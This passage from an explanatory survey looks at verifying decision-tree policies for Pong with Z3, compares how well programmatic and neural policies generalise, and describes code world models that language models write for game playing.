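The Pong tree lost no strength, but Bastani and colleagues proved very little about it. They took five random situations and calculated how far each could change before the tree chose a different action. Each calculation took under three seconds. For a comparable neural network, a leading verification tool took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the situations and timed out after an hour on the fifth. The team could not prove that the tree never loses at Atari Pong, because they had no exact model of how the game moves the ball and the opponent.

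They therefore wrote a simpler Pong with exact physics and a wall in place of the opponent. VIPER produced a 31-node tree that got a perfect score in testing. Both the ball's motion and the tree's choices follow linear formulas in each region of the game, so the statement "the paddle misses the ball" can be written as a set of linear inequalities. A program called Z3 can then search for a starting position that satisfies them all. Checking 40 steps is enough, because by then the ball must have come down and either bounced back or been lost. If it always bounces back, the same argument applies to the next 40 steps.

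Z3 found a position in which the tree loses. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. Tests had not revealed this. The original network handled that case correctly, so copying had introduced the error. The researchers found that they could fix it either by adding a question at the top of the tree that leads to a safer action or by making the paddle slightly longer. After each repair, Z3 proved in about five seconds that the player never loses if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen with at least a minimum vertical speed.

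Unlike test games, a proof of this kind covers positions that nobody has tried. It also doesn't require anyone to understand the tree, which matters because trees grow quickly as tasks get harder. In a simulation of a running animal, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to follow. It scored 4,014, about 4% below the network's 4,189.

None of this extends easily to chess or Go. *MAVIPER* (2022), which adapts VIPER to several interacting agents, points out that VIPER copies networks trained with single-agent methods. A proof for Go would have to cover every possible opponent instead of a wall. In Atari Pong, the tree also relies on other software to turn the screen into positions and speeds, and the calculations start from those values.

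### Do programs generalise better than networks?

Researchers often claim that strategies written as programs are easier to verify and cope better with unfamiliar situations. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compared short driving programs with a neural network on racetracks that neither had trained on, and the network crashed significantly more often. A computer verified in half a second that one program's steering satisfied a smoothness condition. According to the paper, the programs still had much room for improvement on new tracks.

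*Hierarchical Programmatic Reinforcement Learning via Learning to Compose Programs* (2023) reports a similar advantage for LEAPS, an earlier system that produces human-readable programs. But LEAPS learned from a fixed collection of generated programs and had difficulty producing longer or more complex ones. So a readable strategy can be weaker only because the best one is too long for the system to write.

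*Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (Lelis, 2025) re-examined the experiments of four papers that had found programs to generalise better than neural players, and found that neural players could do equally well after simple changes to their training. One change was to use a simpler network with the same few inputs as the program. A driver that reads only a few sensors can't memorise the scenery of its training track, whether it is a program or a network. Another change was to the reward, to allow more cautious behaviour, because a car that drives slowly is less likely to crash on an unfamiliar bend.

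These results suggest that at least some of the benefits researchers had credited to programs in the earlier comparisons came from the programs' inputs and rewards. Kansky and colleagues partly avoided this problem in Breakout by also testing A3C with object information, but the systems still differed in other ways, including how they learned and planned.

Lelis thinks the usual tests undervalue programs. He calls for tasks that need programming constructs such as a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. Programs can also have an advantage in Nim, which needs no stack. A short loop calculates the nim-sum for any number of heaps, while Zhou and Riis's network did worse as they added heaps. That advantage depends on finding the right loop, and a program that learned only the patterns of five-heap Nim would fail on seven heaps too.

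### Rules written by a language model

Language models can now write such programs. In the Google DeepMind study *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) have a language model write a game's rules as Python code, which a tree search then uses to play. They call this program a code world model. MuZero also learned to predict what each move does, but it did so inside a neural network. A person can compare the Python code with the rulebook line by line.

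The method works as follows:

1. A program plays a few complete games with random moves and records them.
2. The language model receives the recordings and a written description of the rules, and writes functions that list the legal moves, carry out a move, recognise the end of the game and calculate the score.
3. The system turns every recorded move into tests. For example, the code has to produce the same next position as the recording.
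4. It sends errors back to the language model, which revises the code until it passes every test or the budget runs out.
5. During a game, Monte Carlo tree search uses the code to look ahead.

The language model also writes functions that estimate who is winning. There are no correct answers to test these against, so the researchers have it write several and choose one by a tournament. For games with hidden cards or pieces, it writes another function that guesses what has happened out of sight. Tests can show whether a guess fits everything the player has seen, but not whether it is likely. About 70 points of Ataraxos's rating depended on its guesses being likely rather than just possible.

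Lehrach and colleagues tested their player on ten games, five with hidden information and five without. They invented four of the games for the study, so those could not have been in the language model's training data. Their player matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model that chose its moves directly, in nine games. Language models that play directly often attempt illegal moves, which correct code prevents.

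The main weakness is that code can pass the tests and still be wrong. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) noted that code often fails to cover everything that can happen in an environment. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduced the advantage over direct play in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, but found that perfect accuracy on random games doesn't mean the code is good enough to play with. Rules that rarely apply were central to that test.

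Suppose a rule matters in one of every 10,000 positions that random play reaches, and the code is tested on 1,000 recorded moves from such play. The chance that no test involves the rule is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%, so code that omits it will usually pass. Skilled players may reach such positions much more often. If the faulty code allows an illegal capture, for example, the search may favor moves that lead to it, because every line that contains the capture scores well. More search can make up for a poor evaluation but not for a wrong rule. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) therefore claims strong play only for code that follows the real rules, not for all code that runs.

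This kind of error is easier to find and fix than KataGo's misjudgement of circular groups, which persisted through repeated retraining. Someone who knows the game can list its rare rules, write a test for each and correct one function without affecting the rest.

The loss in strength is hard to judge, because beating a language model that plays directly is a lower standard than beating a program trained for one game. Lehrach and colleagues acknowledge that such specialised programs can play strongly. Newer language models may also play better without the code than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. In games without hidden information, the learned judgement lies in how the language model reads the rules and estimates who is winning, and the search then chooses the moves. The strategy remains hard to follow, as it was with AlphaZero, which also had exact, readable rules.
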